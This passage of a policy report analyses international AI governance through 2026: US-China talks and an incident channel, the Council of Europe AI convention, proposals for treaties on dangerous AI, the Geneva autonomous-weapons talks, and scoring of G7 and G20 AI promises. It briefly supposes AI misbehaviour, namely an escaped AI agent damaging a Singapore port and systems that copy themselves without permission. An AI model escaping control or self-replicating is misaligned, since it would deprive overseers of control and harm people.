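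The Chinese readout does not mention military AI. The American account is plausible, because Xi's sentence on human control is compatible with what Bessent described and China had accepted similar language about nuclear weapons. But the account so far has much less support than the Lima understanding, which both governments published. On 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

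Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also met in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued a joint declaration that does not mention AI. The full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers four points: UN reform, oil products, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. On nuclear weapons, the three presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it.

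In May, Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua University, had proposed that China and the United States extend their understanding on human control to Russia, Britain and France. Six months later the Russian, Chinese and US presidents met and agreed a text on nuclear risk. It was an obvious place for the Lima sentence, but they left it out. Russia may have objected, or nobody may have suggested including it. The new nuclear dialogue could still take it up.

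### Whether the November round took place

It is unclear whether the November round took place. The two governments had announced it in September, and it was still due on 17 November, two days before the presidents met. There appears to be no public report of a separate meeting of officials on AI after that. The Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel, and Bessent spoke afterwards about the presidents' understanding on military AI but not about a round of talks.

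China's commerce ministry did announce a video meeting of the new Board of Trade, through which the two countries negotiate tariff cuts. The announcement came on 19 November, six days after the meeting, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Officials willing to publicise a video call on tariffs would probably have mentioned a round on AI too. But they may have kept quiet about a round that dealt with military matters or cyberattacks, so their silence is weak evidence that the two governments missed the deadline.

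They may also regard the Shenzhen meeting as the November round. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said before the trip that it would advance the new dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. If the meeting was the November round, its only reported result is the understanding on military AI, and the exchange on testing has yet to appear. The presidents met for an hour and spent much of it on trade, so the meeting would have been a poor setting for that exchange anyway.

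The September agreement set a month for talks, which most dialogue clauses don't do, but it gave outsiders no way to tell whether the governments had kept to it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the presidents also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. If the plan covers AI, it could become the first text on the subject that the two governments have written together. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

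### How much the talks should try to cover

The policy analysts MacCarthy and Schonander favour a modest exchange of technical practice. The record of the talks gives them some support, since the broad conversation in Geneva produced nothing specific, while the narrower subjects of nuclear launch decisions and incident warnings led to results that both governments acknowledged. Comparing test methods is also one of the few activities that would benefit both sides without requiring either to slow down.

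Better AI testing would benefit both the United States and China and has been an obvious, modest subject for an exchange since 2024, but no round of technical work has been reported. One difficulty may be that the American body that tests frontier models belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip export controls. Chinese specialists would be sharing findings with colleagues of the people restricting their hardware. China is also outside the international network of AI institutes, where such exchanges are routine.

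Others favor a larger bargain, in which negotiators would handle both chips and AI safety, and the United States could offer China better chips in return for more care from Chinese developers. A Carnegie Endowment publication rejects this idea. The bargain has a serious weakness, because China could use the chips immediately and Washington could not take them back, while a promise to test models carefully is hard to check and easy to abandon. More chips would also help Chinese developers build the more capable models that the promise was meant to make safe.

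So far there is no record of such a trade. Washington tightened its chip rules on 16 November, and the presidents still discussed AI risk three days later. Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, remained the most advanced one that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. If that continues, Washington would have to offer better chips to get anything in return, which would make the bargain even less attractive to it. However, China keeps linking the two subjects. It raised chip controls in Geneva, and Xi told Trump in September and November that the two countries should lengthen their list of cooperation and shorten their list of problems. Moving AI into the trade talks makes a bargain easier to propose, though nobody has yet proposed one in public.

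Chinese experts who wrote around the time of Trump's visit were mostly closer to the modest position. Xiao called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and suggested technical exchanges on evaluating models, joint or parallel exercises, talks on terminology, and ways to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wanted incident reporting and early warning, but on reciprocal terms. Cai thought China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk assessments that the United States alone had designed.

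Four months later the two governments agreed on the incident channel, one of the things the experts had hoped for. The experts may have influenced the decision, or they may have known what officials were already considering. AI Safety China cautions that the experts' views are not government policy.

Sun thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic, but he wanted the two countries to go further by agreeing on red lines and more detailed methods for assessing risk. This would address the weakness of the Lima understanding, since most of the danger comes before the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Nothing in the accounts of 2026 suggests that the governments have started this work. If Bessent's version is right, they extended the principle to other weapons before working out what it requires for nuclear ones.

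The American government's aims have changed. In May, Bessent mainly wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. By November he was talking about testing before release, human judgement and incident warnings, a fuller safety agenda that was closer to what the Chinese experts had asked for. He still thought an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The two views are compatible, but the second gives American developers a reason to hurry, which makes careful testing harder.

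### What the talks owe to the forums

People often say that leaders' summits are valuable because they give rivals a chance to meet. The table shows how far this is true of AI.

| Meeting | Around an APEC summit? | New result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Yes | Plan for talks between governments |
| Geneva, May 2024 | No | None announced |
| Lima, November 2024 | Yes | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
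| Busan, October 2025 | Yes | None, though China named AI as a field for cooperation |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No | Plan for a new dialogue |
| New York, September 2026 | No | First AI talks in the trade channel |
| Washington, September 2026 | No | Incident channel and a November round |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Yes | Human involvement in military decisions, on the American account |

Half of the meetings took place around an APEC summit, including both of Biden's. An annual summit lets the presidents meet without either having to ask the other for an invitation, which helps most when relations are poor. In 2026 relations were good enough for two state visits, which produced the dialogue and the incident channel. APEC's contribution was largely logistical. In 2025 Trump met Xi in Busan and left South Korea before the other APEC leaders began their meeting.

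The two presidents discussed subjects that the forums avoided. On the day that 21 leaders adopted an Outlook with nothing on control of AI, Xi raised it with Trump separately. The UN's scientific panel and its Dialogue are not allowed to deal with military AI, so the bilateral talks are one of the few places where the two countries can discuss it. But the results are too limited to support the claim that the two countries can settle what a forum can't. The Lima understanding is one sentence long, the incident channel has no published rules, and the understanding on military AI is known only from one government's account.

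The US-China talks do leave out other states. No third government took part in any of the meetings, and the Shenzhen text omitted AI because the Russian president was present. Other countries could still benefit from the talks, since a war started by a misread AI accident would harm them too. But if an escaped AI agent damaged a port in Singapore, nothing Washington and Beijing have announced would require either to tell the Singaporean government.

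In 2024 China argued that AI rules should rest on broad consensus and not come from a small group of countries. Its position is now awkward because it has since been negotiating bilaterally with the United States. Chinese experts are divided on the two-country approach. Cai warned that AI governance must not become a closed club and had to include the Global South, while the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank, argued that only China and the United States could drive the world towards an effective framework.

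These views need not conflict if the two governments publish some of what they agree. Deciding which AI incidents are serious enough to report to each other would give them a definition that almost every other country lacks, and they could publish it without disclosing any incidents. Costa Rica has asked for compatible incident reports before the UN Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, and a threshold already used by Washington and Beijing would be a strong candidate for a common standard.

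## The Council of Europe convention and the case for a binding treaty

The only treaty that sets rules of conduct for AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The EU and eleven other non-members, including the United States, Japan and Canada, helped to negotiate the convention. The United States also has understandings on AI with China, but none of them is a treaty.

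The convention clearly meets the legal definition of a treaty. Governments that join must ratify it and are called "Parties". Their duties are worded with "shall", but are much lighter than the treaty form suggests.

### What a party has to do

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mostly requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures towards some goal. Parties must keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, and try to stop AI from undermining democratic institutions and courts. If an AI system could significantly affect people's rights, they must be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information to contest the system's decisions.

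Article 16 comes closest to AI safety. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing a system before its first use. Governments must also assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban, though they may conclude that none does. The convention does not mention frontier models, biological weapons or loss of control. Article 16 could still apply to a model that helped someone kill thousands of people, since that would affect human rights, but the negotiators were mostly thinking of discrimination, surveillance and automated decisions.

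The word "maintain" lets a government with suitable laws leave them unchanged. The Council of Europe (2024) confirms this in the convention's explanatory report and adds that no provision is intended to create new human rights obligations. It also accepts "non-legally binding measures" and guidance as ways to carry out the convention, so a government can meet some of its treaty duties with a voluntary code.

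Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the published drafts and found that earlier versions were stronger. The first drafts covered private companies directly and gave individuals specific rights, such as having a person review a decision. In July 2023 the negotiators removed the direct coverage of companies and most of these rights. Civil society groups blamed the United States, but the negotiating positions are confidential, so outsiders can't establish who asked for what. Stoyanova also argues that general wording doesn't necessarily weaken the duties, because courts and governments have to read them together with existing human rights law.

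### Companies, national security and unreleased models

Parties must apply the convention in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, they only have to "address risks and impacts". They can do this by applying the convention's principles to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and each party must declare which it has chosen. Norway and the EU chose to apply the principles, which the EU will do through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors.

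This choice is the most important part of the convention for AI safety because nearly all frontier developers are private companies. According to the explanatory report, the "other measures" may be voluntary, so a party could arguably cite the G7's voluntary Hiroshima questionnaire as part of how it meets a binding obligation.

The convention does not cover national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security clause a "blanket exemption" that applies whatever kind of organisation carries out the work. "Blanket" is slightly too strong, because such activities must still comply with other international law, and a system with both security and civilian uses remains covered for the civilian ones. But governments increasingly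 treat frontier models as a security matter. The American order that led Anthropic to shut down two models in June 2026 cited national security, and a party that reasoned the same way could exempt a good deal of frontier AI.

The convention also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. Developers first discover many dangerous abilities during this period. The one duty that still covers it is that parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange" information about significant risks, including those that arise in research. This clause makes dialogue binding, and its subject is clearer than that of most dialogue clauses in summit texts, but "as appropriate" lets each government decide when it applies.

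### Follow-up and legal status

A Conference of the Parties, made up of the governments that have joined, is to oversee the convention. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and "periodically" after that. The conference's recommendations are not binding, and it has no fixed schedule of meetings. Each party also needs an independent domestic body with enough power and expertise to supervise compliance. If two parties disagree about what the convention requires, they must negotiate or use another peaceful method, and neither can take the other to court without its consent.

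The European Court of Human Rights may give the AI convention more effect than the convention's own procedures do. The court does not enforce that convention, but Stoyanova notes that the court regularly uses other treaties to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights, under which individuals can sue their governments.

None of the follow-up has started, because the convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. On 23 October 2026, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl, listed 21 signatories and one ratification. No other ratifications seem to have followed by early December. Online claims that the convention took effect in November 2025 are wrong.

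The EU's ratification, which Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May, is the only one so far. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, and none of its 27 countries has signed separately, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from Council of Europe member states. The 15 that have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Ukraine, are the most likely to provide them. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so even if four signatories ratified in December 2026, it would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

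The United States signed in September 2024 and has not ratified. China, India and Russia have not signed.

### What legal force adds

The table compares the convention with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit, which companies made and no court can enforce.

| Question | Council of Europe convention | Seoul company commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to act? | Each party, which chooses how to deal with private companies | The 20 companies that signed |
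| What are they to do? | Have measures to protect rights and manage risks; existing ones may be enough | Set limits on risk, publish a safety framework, and not develop or deploy a model that cannot stay within the limits |
| By when? | A first report within two years of joining | A framework by the Paris summit in February 2025 |
| Who checks? | An independent body in each country and the Conference of the Parties | Nobody officially; outside researchers read the frameworks |
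| What happens next? | More reports; negotiation if parties disagree | No agreed consequence |

The companies promised far more than the governments did. Following the Seoul commitments might require a developer to abandon a model, whereas a government could comply with the convention without stopping any company from building anything. The convention has stronger provisions for oversight and follow-up, at least on paper.

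In the earlier example of safety tests, a government kept its promise only if p × R, the chance of being caught times the loss of standing, was greater than 1. Making the promise binding raises R, because breaking it becomes a legal wrong. If R rises from 4 to 10, the government will keep its word when the chance of being caught is above 10 per cent, instead of 25. But if nobody inspects and p is 2 per cent, it will break the promise whether or not it is binding. A treaty on testing would need inspectors as well as binding obligations, and the convention leaves inspection to the parties themselves.

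### How the OECD's definition became law

The convention's definition of an AI system came from a non-binding 2019 OECD recommendation. OECD members approved a revised version of the definition on 8 November 2023, as *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported. The old version described a machine that pursues "human-defined" objectives by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. The OECD dropped "human-defined" because a system can learn objectives that nobody programmed into it. It added "content" to the list of outputs so that the definition would clearly cover systems that generate text and images. It also added that a system "infers" from its input how to produce an output.

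One aim of the revision was to align the definition with rules that the EU and Japan were preparing. The EU's legislators were then in the last weeks of negotiating the AI Act. Karathanasis (2023) compared the new text with the European Parliament's draft and found them close, except that the draft lacked four terms: "infer", "input", "content" and "adaptiveness". The final Act has all four. The OECD also seems to have borrowed from the EU. It replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones to match other international processes, and the Parliament's draft already used "physical".

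The Council of Europe's negotiators finished their draft convention in March 2024, four months after the OECD revised its definition of an AI system. They copied that definition almost exactly, changing little more than "can influence" to "may influence". Their explanatory report says that common terminology makes it easier for countries to cooperate and to apply different texts consistently. In the AI Act, much the same definition now determines which products the law covers, and so which companies a regulator can fine.

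A definition is probably the easiest thing to carry from a non-binding text into a treaty, because everyone benefits from shared terms and nobody has to give anything up. The explanatory report also lists the Hiroshima code among the texts the negotiators took into account, and the Bletchley Declaration among those that inspired them. The convention has no counterpart to the declaration's warning of catastrophic harm from frontier models.

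### Proposals for a treaty on dangerous AI

Several groups want an agreement that would deal with that harm directly. The best-known proposal is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa, now a co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, announced at the General Assembly on 22 September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers. The call urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on robustly enforced red lines, meaning uses and behaviours of AI that are never acceptable. Possible examples include AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission. The call asks for an international agreement but leaves open whether it should be a treaty. With less than a month until the deadline, governments have not reached an agreement.

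*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and suggests a treaty that would apply above a threshold of computing power. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. The international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risk was unacceptable. The network exists, but its members now compare test methods and have no such authority.

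In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default, published a much stricter draft by Scher and colleagues. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. This limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, so it would stop developers from training anything close to today's frontier models from scratch. Governments would also have to register advanced chips and keep all but small clusters of them in monitored buildings.

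The argument for a treaty of this kind is strongest where non-binding promises are least reliable. In the safety-test example, both governments would gain from an agreement that each could trust the other to keep, but neither can get that result alone.

### Verification, speed, ratification and rivalry

Trust would depend on verification, and AI is in some ways easier to monitor than people assume. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, most of them made in Taiwan, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could count the chips, but they would find it harder to tell what the chips are doing, since a data centre serving customers looks much the same from outside as one training a forbidden model. Inspectors who examined the computations closely enough to be sure might also learn a company's secrets.

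Progress in algorithms would also weaken a treaty that set a fixed cap on computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power after two years. The cap would soon permit models it was meant to prevent, and inspectors would have to watch more data centres.

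Treaties are not designed to be revised that quickly. The Council of Europe began examining the idea of a legal framework for AI in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. Seven years later, its convention is still not in force. Once it is, an amendment will take effect only after every party has accepted it. Negotiators can partly avoid this problem by putting numbers in an annex that a technical committee can change, but governments must then agree to let a committee tighten limits on their own companies.

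The two-thirds vote required in the US Senate is another obstacle. The current administration has shown no sign of asking senators to approve even the light convention that its predecessor signed. An agreement between the two presidents would not need the Senate's approval, but the next US president could drop it.

Rivalry makes a binding treaty harder to agree on. A government that thinks it is ahead may prefer to race rather than sign a treaty, and one that thinks it is behind may suspect that a cap would keep it behind. Excluding the rivals would make agreement easier, but a treaty that left out either the United States or China would not cover many of the developers it was meant to control.

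### Autonomous weapons: a mandate without a legal form

The talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, had already run into several of these obstacles. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. They had discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years when they began a review of the convention in Geneva on 16 November 2026.

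Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), summarising the Guardian's account, reports that more than 100 states wanted a binding law on autonomous weapons. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others led a group that wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year. On 21 November, after an all-night session, the UN conference in Geneva settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, without deciding whether it will be binding. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write the instrument, and that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

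Reporters described the same decision differently. Bot Mutiny's headline said the talks had collapsed, while The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presented the outcome as progress towards a treaty. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) is probably the most accurate. The parties moved from discussing the subject to drafting a text, which they had not managed in 13 years. But the words "by consensus" mean that Russia or the United States can still keep legal duties out of it. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from both countries.

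The American position does not contradict what Bessent had reported the day before, that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in military decisions. Like the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, what Bessent described was an understanding between two presidents, and either can interpret it for himself. Most governments in Geneva were asking for a rule that others could hold them to.

States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 1996 that convention produced only weak limits on landmines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban elsewhere. They signed one by the end of 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. The ban has greatly reduced the use and trade of mines, though five European countries near Russia have recently left it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major military powers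 might still stigmatise the weapons and limit their spread, but it would not bind the states most likely to build them first.

### Do soft texts prepare treaties or replace them?

Supporters of summit statements often present them as a first step that lets governments settle the vocabulary and get used to working together, so that they can write a treaty when they are ready. The best precedent is the treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents. In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published non-binding guidelines on how countries should warn their neighbours of a release of radioactive material. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union admitted the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Negotiators then used the guidelines as a basis for the treaty, which they drafted in about a month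 that summer. It opened for signature on 26 September and entered into force on 27 October.

The guidelines did not make the Soviet government give a warning, and they would probably not have become a treaty so soon without the explosion. They helped because experts had already worked out what a warning should contain, so governments could act within months, while they still had the political will.

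Critics reply that a soft text can use up that political will. A government under pressure to act can sign a declaration, announce success and wait for attention to move elsewhere. Forests are the clearest precedent. Several governments wanted a forest treaty at the Rio Earth Summit of 1992, but countries with large forests, including Malaysia and India, resisted, and the summit adopted a "non-legally binding" statement of principles instead. A series of UN forest bodies followed, and in 2007 the General Assembly adopted another non-binding text. There is still no global treaty on forests. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov argued in *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2020) that governments set up powerless bodies like the UN Forum on Forests partly to relieve the pressure for real rules.

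It is hard to prove that the non-binding principles blocked the treaty, since the countries that opposed a convention in 1992 might have kept opposing it anyway. The principles resulted from the failure to agree on a convention as much as they caused later failures. Still, the forum gave governments a place to refer the subject every year and a reason to say they were dealing with it.

The two cases differ mainly in how much a treaty would have required countries to give up. Warning a neighbour about radiation takes little effort, and every country might one day need such a warning. A forest treaty would have restricted how some countries used their own land, largely for the benefit of others. AI incident reporting resembles the nuclear case. If officials use the US-China channel or the UN Dialogue to agree now on which incidents to report and what a warning should say, governments will have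 a text to start from after a serious accident. Limits on training frontier models are closer to the forest case, because they would restrict a few countries that see the models as a source of power. Repeated statements about "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI are unlikely to lead to such limits by themselves.

Under the drafting mandate for autonomous weapons, experts could produce a non-binding text with precise rules on human control, which could later become a treaty almost word for word. If they produce a vague text in 2028, the states that want binding rules will have to choose between signing it and leaving the forum, as Canada did over mines.

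## What the statements have in common and whether they are kept

A non-binding text can help prepare for a treaty only if governments act on it in the meantime, and most such texts on AI give them little to act on. The table gives answers to the five questions for 16 of these texts, in date order. Ministers agreed the Seoul and Chapel Hill texts. The last column shows how a bilateral deal (US-China) and a treaty (Council of Europe) compare.

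| Text | Who is to act? | What are they to do? | By when? | Who checks? | What happens next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | AI developers | Eleven actions, including testing for dangerous abilities | No date | The OECD publishes answers but does not verify them | Yearly updates |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Governments | Study frontier risks together, write their own policies | No date | Nobody | A meeting in 2024 |
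| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Ministers, with companies | Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk | The Paris summit | Nobody | The Paris summit |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Each party | Have measures to protect rights and manage risks | First report two years after joining | National bodies and the Conference of the Parties | More reports |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Governments | Widen access, address risks to information | No date | Nobody | Four other events |
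| G7 Kananaskis statement, 2025 | Governments | Spread the use of AI | End of 2025, for an energy plan | Nobody | Ministers' meetings |
| BRICS Rio statement, 2025 | Mainly the United Nations | Govern AI globally | No date | Nobody | Nothing specific |
| UN resolution 79/325, 2025 | UN officials, 40 scientists, two co-chairs | One report and one meeting a year | 2026 and 2027 | The General Assembly | A review from September 2027 |
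| ASEAN safety network declaration, 2025 | Ministers, with Malaysia leading | Set up the network | During 2026, by a later announcement | Ministers | An office in Kuala Lumpur |
| APEC Gyeongju initiative, 2025 | Economies and working groups | Share practices, train people | Programme ends in 2030 | Two working groups | A final review in 2030 |
| G20 Johannesburg declaration, 2025 | Governments | Cooperate and hold further discussions | No date | Nobody | Nothing specific |
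| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Governments | Foster shared understanding | No date | Nobody | Nothing specific |
| G7 Evian growth statement, 2026 | Finance ministers, central banks, cyber experts | Discuss risks, share information | No date | Nobody | Nothing specific |
| G20 Chapel Hill statement, 2026 | Each government | Favour innovation, use AI in public services | No date | Nobody | The Miami summit |
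| US-China understanding, September 2026 | The two governments | Hold talks, warn of incidents | November 2026, for the talks | Nobody | Further leaders' meetings |
| APEC Shenzhen Outlook, 2026 | Economies | Address scams, data breaches and misuse | No date | Nobody | Nothing specific |

In 11 of the 16 rows, nobody is responsible for checking whether the commitments are kept. In the others, the governments that made the commitments often do the checking themselves, as in APEC's working groups. The convention has the strongest provisions for checking, but it is not in force.

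The statements also rarely set dates, and most of the dates they do set are for a meeting or a document. The Seoul ministers set the only date for something that might have led to limits on developers, and they missed it. The statements tend to give precise tasks to someone other than a government, as in the Hiroshima code and the UN resolution.

### What a passage on AI usually contains

Leaders usually mention AI's benefits before its risks. In the statement that accompanied the Hiroshima code, the G7 (2023) leaders stressed AI's "innovative opportunities and transformative potential" before recognising a need to manage risks. Even the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of catastrophic harm, opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities".

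When leaders mention risks, they mostly use general terms such as "potential risks" or "challenges". The main exceptions are the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement and the Hiroshima code, all from 2023 or 2024.

The statements also show some respect for national differences. APEC's leaders acknowledged "different approaches", and the New Delhi and Chapel Hill texts both mention national sovereignty. Close allies also allow for differences. At the 2024 Apulia summit, G7 leaders promised to make their rules on AI more compatible, while recognising that approaches "may vary across G7 members", according to *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025). John Kirton is a political scientist who directs the University of Toronto's research groups on the G7 and the G20.

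Governments then offer to exchange information or help one another, nearly always voluntarily. The AI for Africa initiative, which the G20 leaders welcomed in Johannesburg, relies on "voluntary technical and financial contributions", according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 leaders adopted declaration in South Africa summit*. Governments often end the passage by saying they hope talks will continue.

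The need for consensus probably explains much of this pattern, since each element removes a reason to object. A government that wants growth sees the benefits first, one that dislikes foreign rules sees its sovereignty respected, and no government has to pay for anything. But drafters also copy from earlier statements. Most of the Johannesburg list of concerns came from a declaration two years older, so similar wording in two statements is weak evidence that governments hold similar views.

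### Three kinds of dialogue clause

The weakest dialogue clauses only express a wish to keep talking. Examples are the "further discussions" promised at Johannesburg, the "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues" in the Paris statement and the Evian leaders' request that finance ministers "further discuss" AI. The Evian request names who should talk, but none of these clauses sets a date, so outsiders can never show that a government has broken one.

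Commitments that name the next meeting are easier to check. At Bletchley, governments said they would meet again in 2024, and they did. The Chengdu forum committed APEC members to policy dialogues at a working group's regular plenary. The United States and China set November 2026 for their next round, but that date is of limited use because they have not announced whether they met.

The strongest clauses are those that create a body and give it a task. At Hiroshima in May 2023, the G7 leaders told ministers to set up a working group for discussions on generative AI by the end of the year, and the code of conduct was ready in October. The UN resolution set a timetable for its scientific panel and its Dialogue, and both have kept to it so far. ASEAN's network also has a mandate, but it had not been formally established nine months after the declaration.

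Five texts from June 2025 or later contain no clause on dialogue about AI risk: the Kananaskis statement, the Gyeongju initiative, the New Delhi declaration, the Shenzhen Outlook and its companion statement on employment. The closest is a promise in the Kananaskis statement, one of 47 listed by Kirton, to identify "opportunities and challenges in deploying AI" with companies and standards bodies. Governments were still discussing risk, as the UN Dialogue and the renewed US-China talks show, but less often in these forums.

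### How the Toronto groups score a promise

The best-known evidence on whether governments keep summit promises comes from two research groups in Toronto. Kirton's G7 group has published compliance reports since 1996, and a sister group has covered the G20 since its first leaders' summit in 2008. Volunteers, many of them students, compile the reports from public sources.

The researchers first identify the promises in a summit's texts. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) requires a promise to be precise, concern future action and politically bind the members themselves. "Will", "commit" and "agree" normally qualify. "Encourage", "promote" and "support" sometimes do, while "welcome", "note" and "recognise the importance" do not. Much of the language on AI safety therefore cannot be scored, such as a statement that a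 government "takes note" of a safety initiative.

The researchers then choose a sample of promises, usually about 20 for a G7 summit, and score each member on each promise. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or unfinished work, and −1 for failing to comply or acting against the promise. The researchers average the scores and convert the result into a percentage.

One of the AI promises from Kananaskis shows how this works. Leaders said they would "sustain investments" in programmes that help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, gave Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the European Union +1 each, and gave Japan and the United States 0. The calculation has three steps:

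- The scores add up to 6.
- Dividing 6 by the eight members gives an average of +0.75.
- Adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100 gives 87.5, which the researchers round to 88 per cent.

Six of the eight members, or 75 per cent, fully kept this promise, but the score is 88 per cent because the other two got half marks. If every member started work on a promise and none finished, the score would be 50 per cent.

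### The results for AI and digital promises

The table lists eight AI promises that the two groups have scored. Seven are from the G7, and one is from the G20's 2023 summit in New Delhi.

| Summit | Promise | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | Promote reskilling programmes | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | Explore ways to share research results and best practices on AI | 100% |
| Cornwall, 2021 | Aim to rally partners around the G7's approach to AI | 94% |
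| Hiroshima, 2023 | Have ministers set up a process for discussions on generative AI | 100% |
| New Delhi, 2023 | Promote cooperation and further discussions on governing AI | 100% |
| Apulia, 2024 | Work to ensure that AI fosters inclusion and equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Sustain investment in AI programmes for smaller firms | 88% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Adopt AI in energy systems and supply chains | 88% |

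Kirton counts 57 promises on AI by G7 leaders between 2018 and 2024, but his average of 92 per cent for such promises rests on only four scores, from 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023. The three later scores bring the sample to seven and the average to 91 per cent. The average is stable, but it comes from a small and unrepresentative group of promises. None of the eight called for a government to test a frontier model, limit its developers or prepare for a loss of control.

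The larger sample for digital subjects gives a lower figure. Scott, in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, counted 332 G7 promises on digital technology, AI and quantum computing. The Toronto group had scored 22 of them, and Scott gives their average as 74 per cent, slightly below the 78 per cent for all subjects. This average is hard to reconcile with the yearly results Scott reports. The lowest is 72 per cent, and those for 2000, 2023 and 2024 are 94 per cent or more, so one would expect an average well above 74.

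There is even less evidence on whether the G20 keeps its AI commitments. Wu and Kaur (2025), in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, assessed 13 of the summit's 174 commitments and found average compliance of 70 per cent. None of the 13 was about AI. The closest, on making digital platforms more transparent and responsible, scored 79 per cent.

### Why the scores flatter governments

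The first problem is how promises are chosen for scoring. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen scored 20 of the 148 promises from Kananaskis. Kirton marks eight of the 47 promises in the AI statement as recognising a risk, and none of the eight was in the sample. The researchers look for promises that governments can act on within a year and for which reliable information is available. These criteria are defensible, but they make AI safety promises less likely to be chosen, because the important work may take years and much of the evidence is secret.

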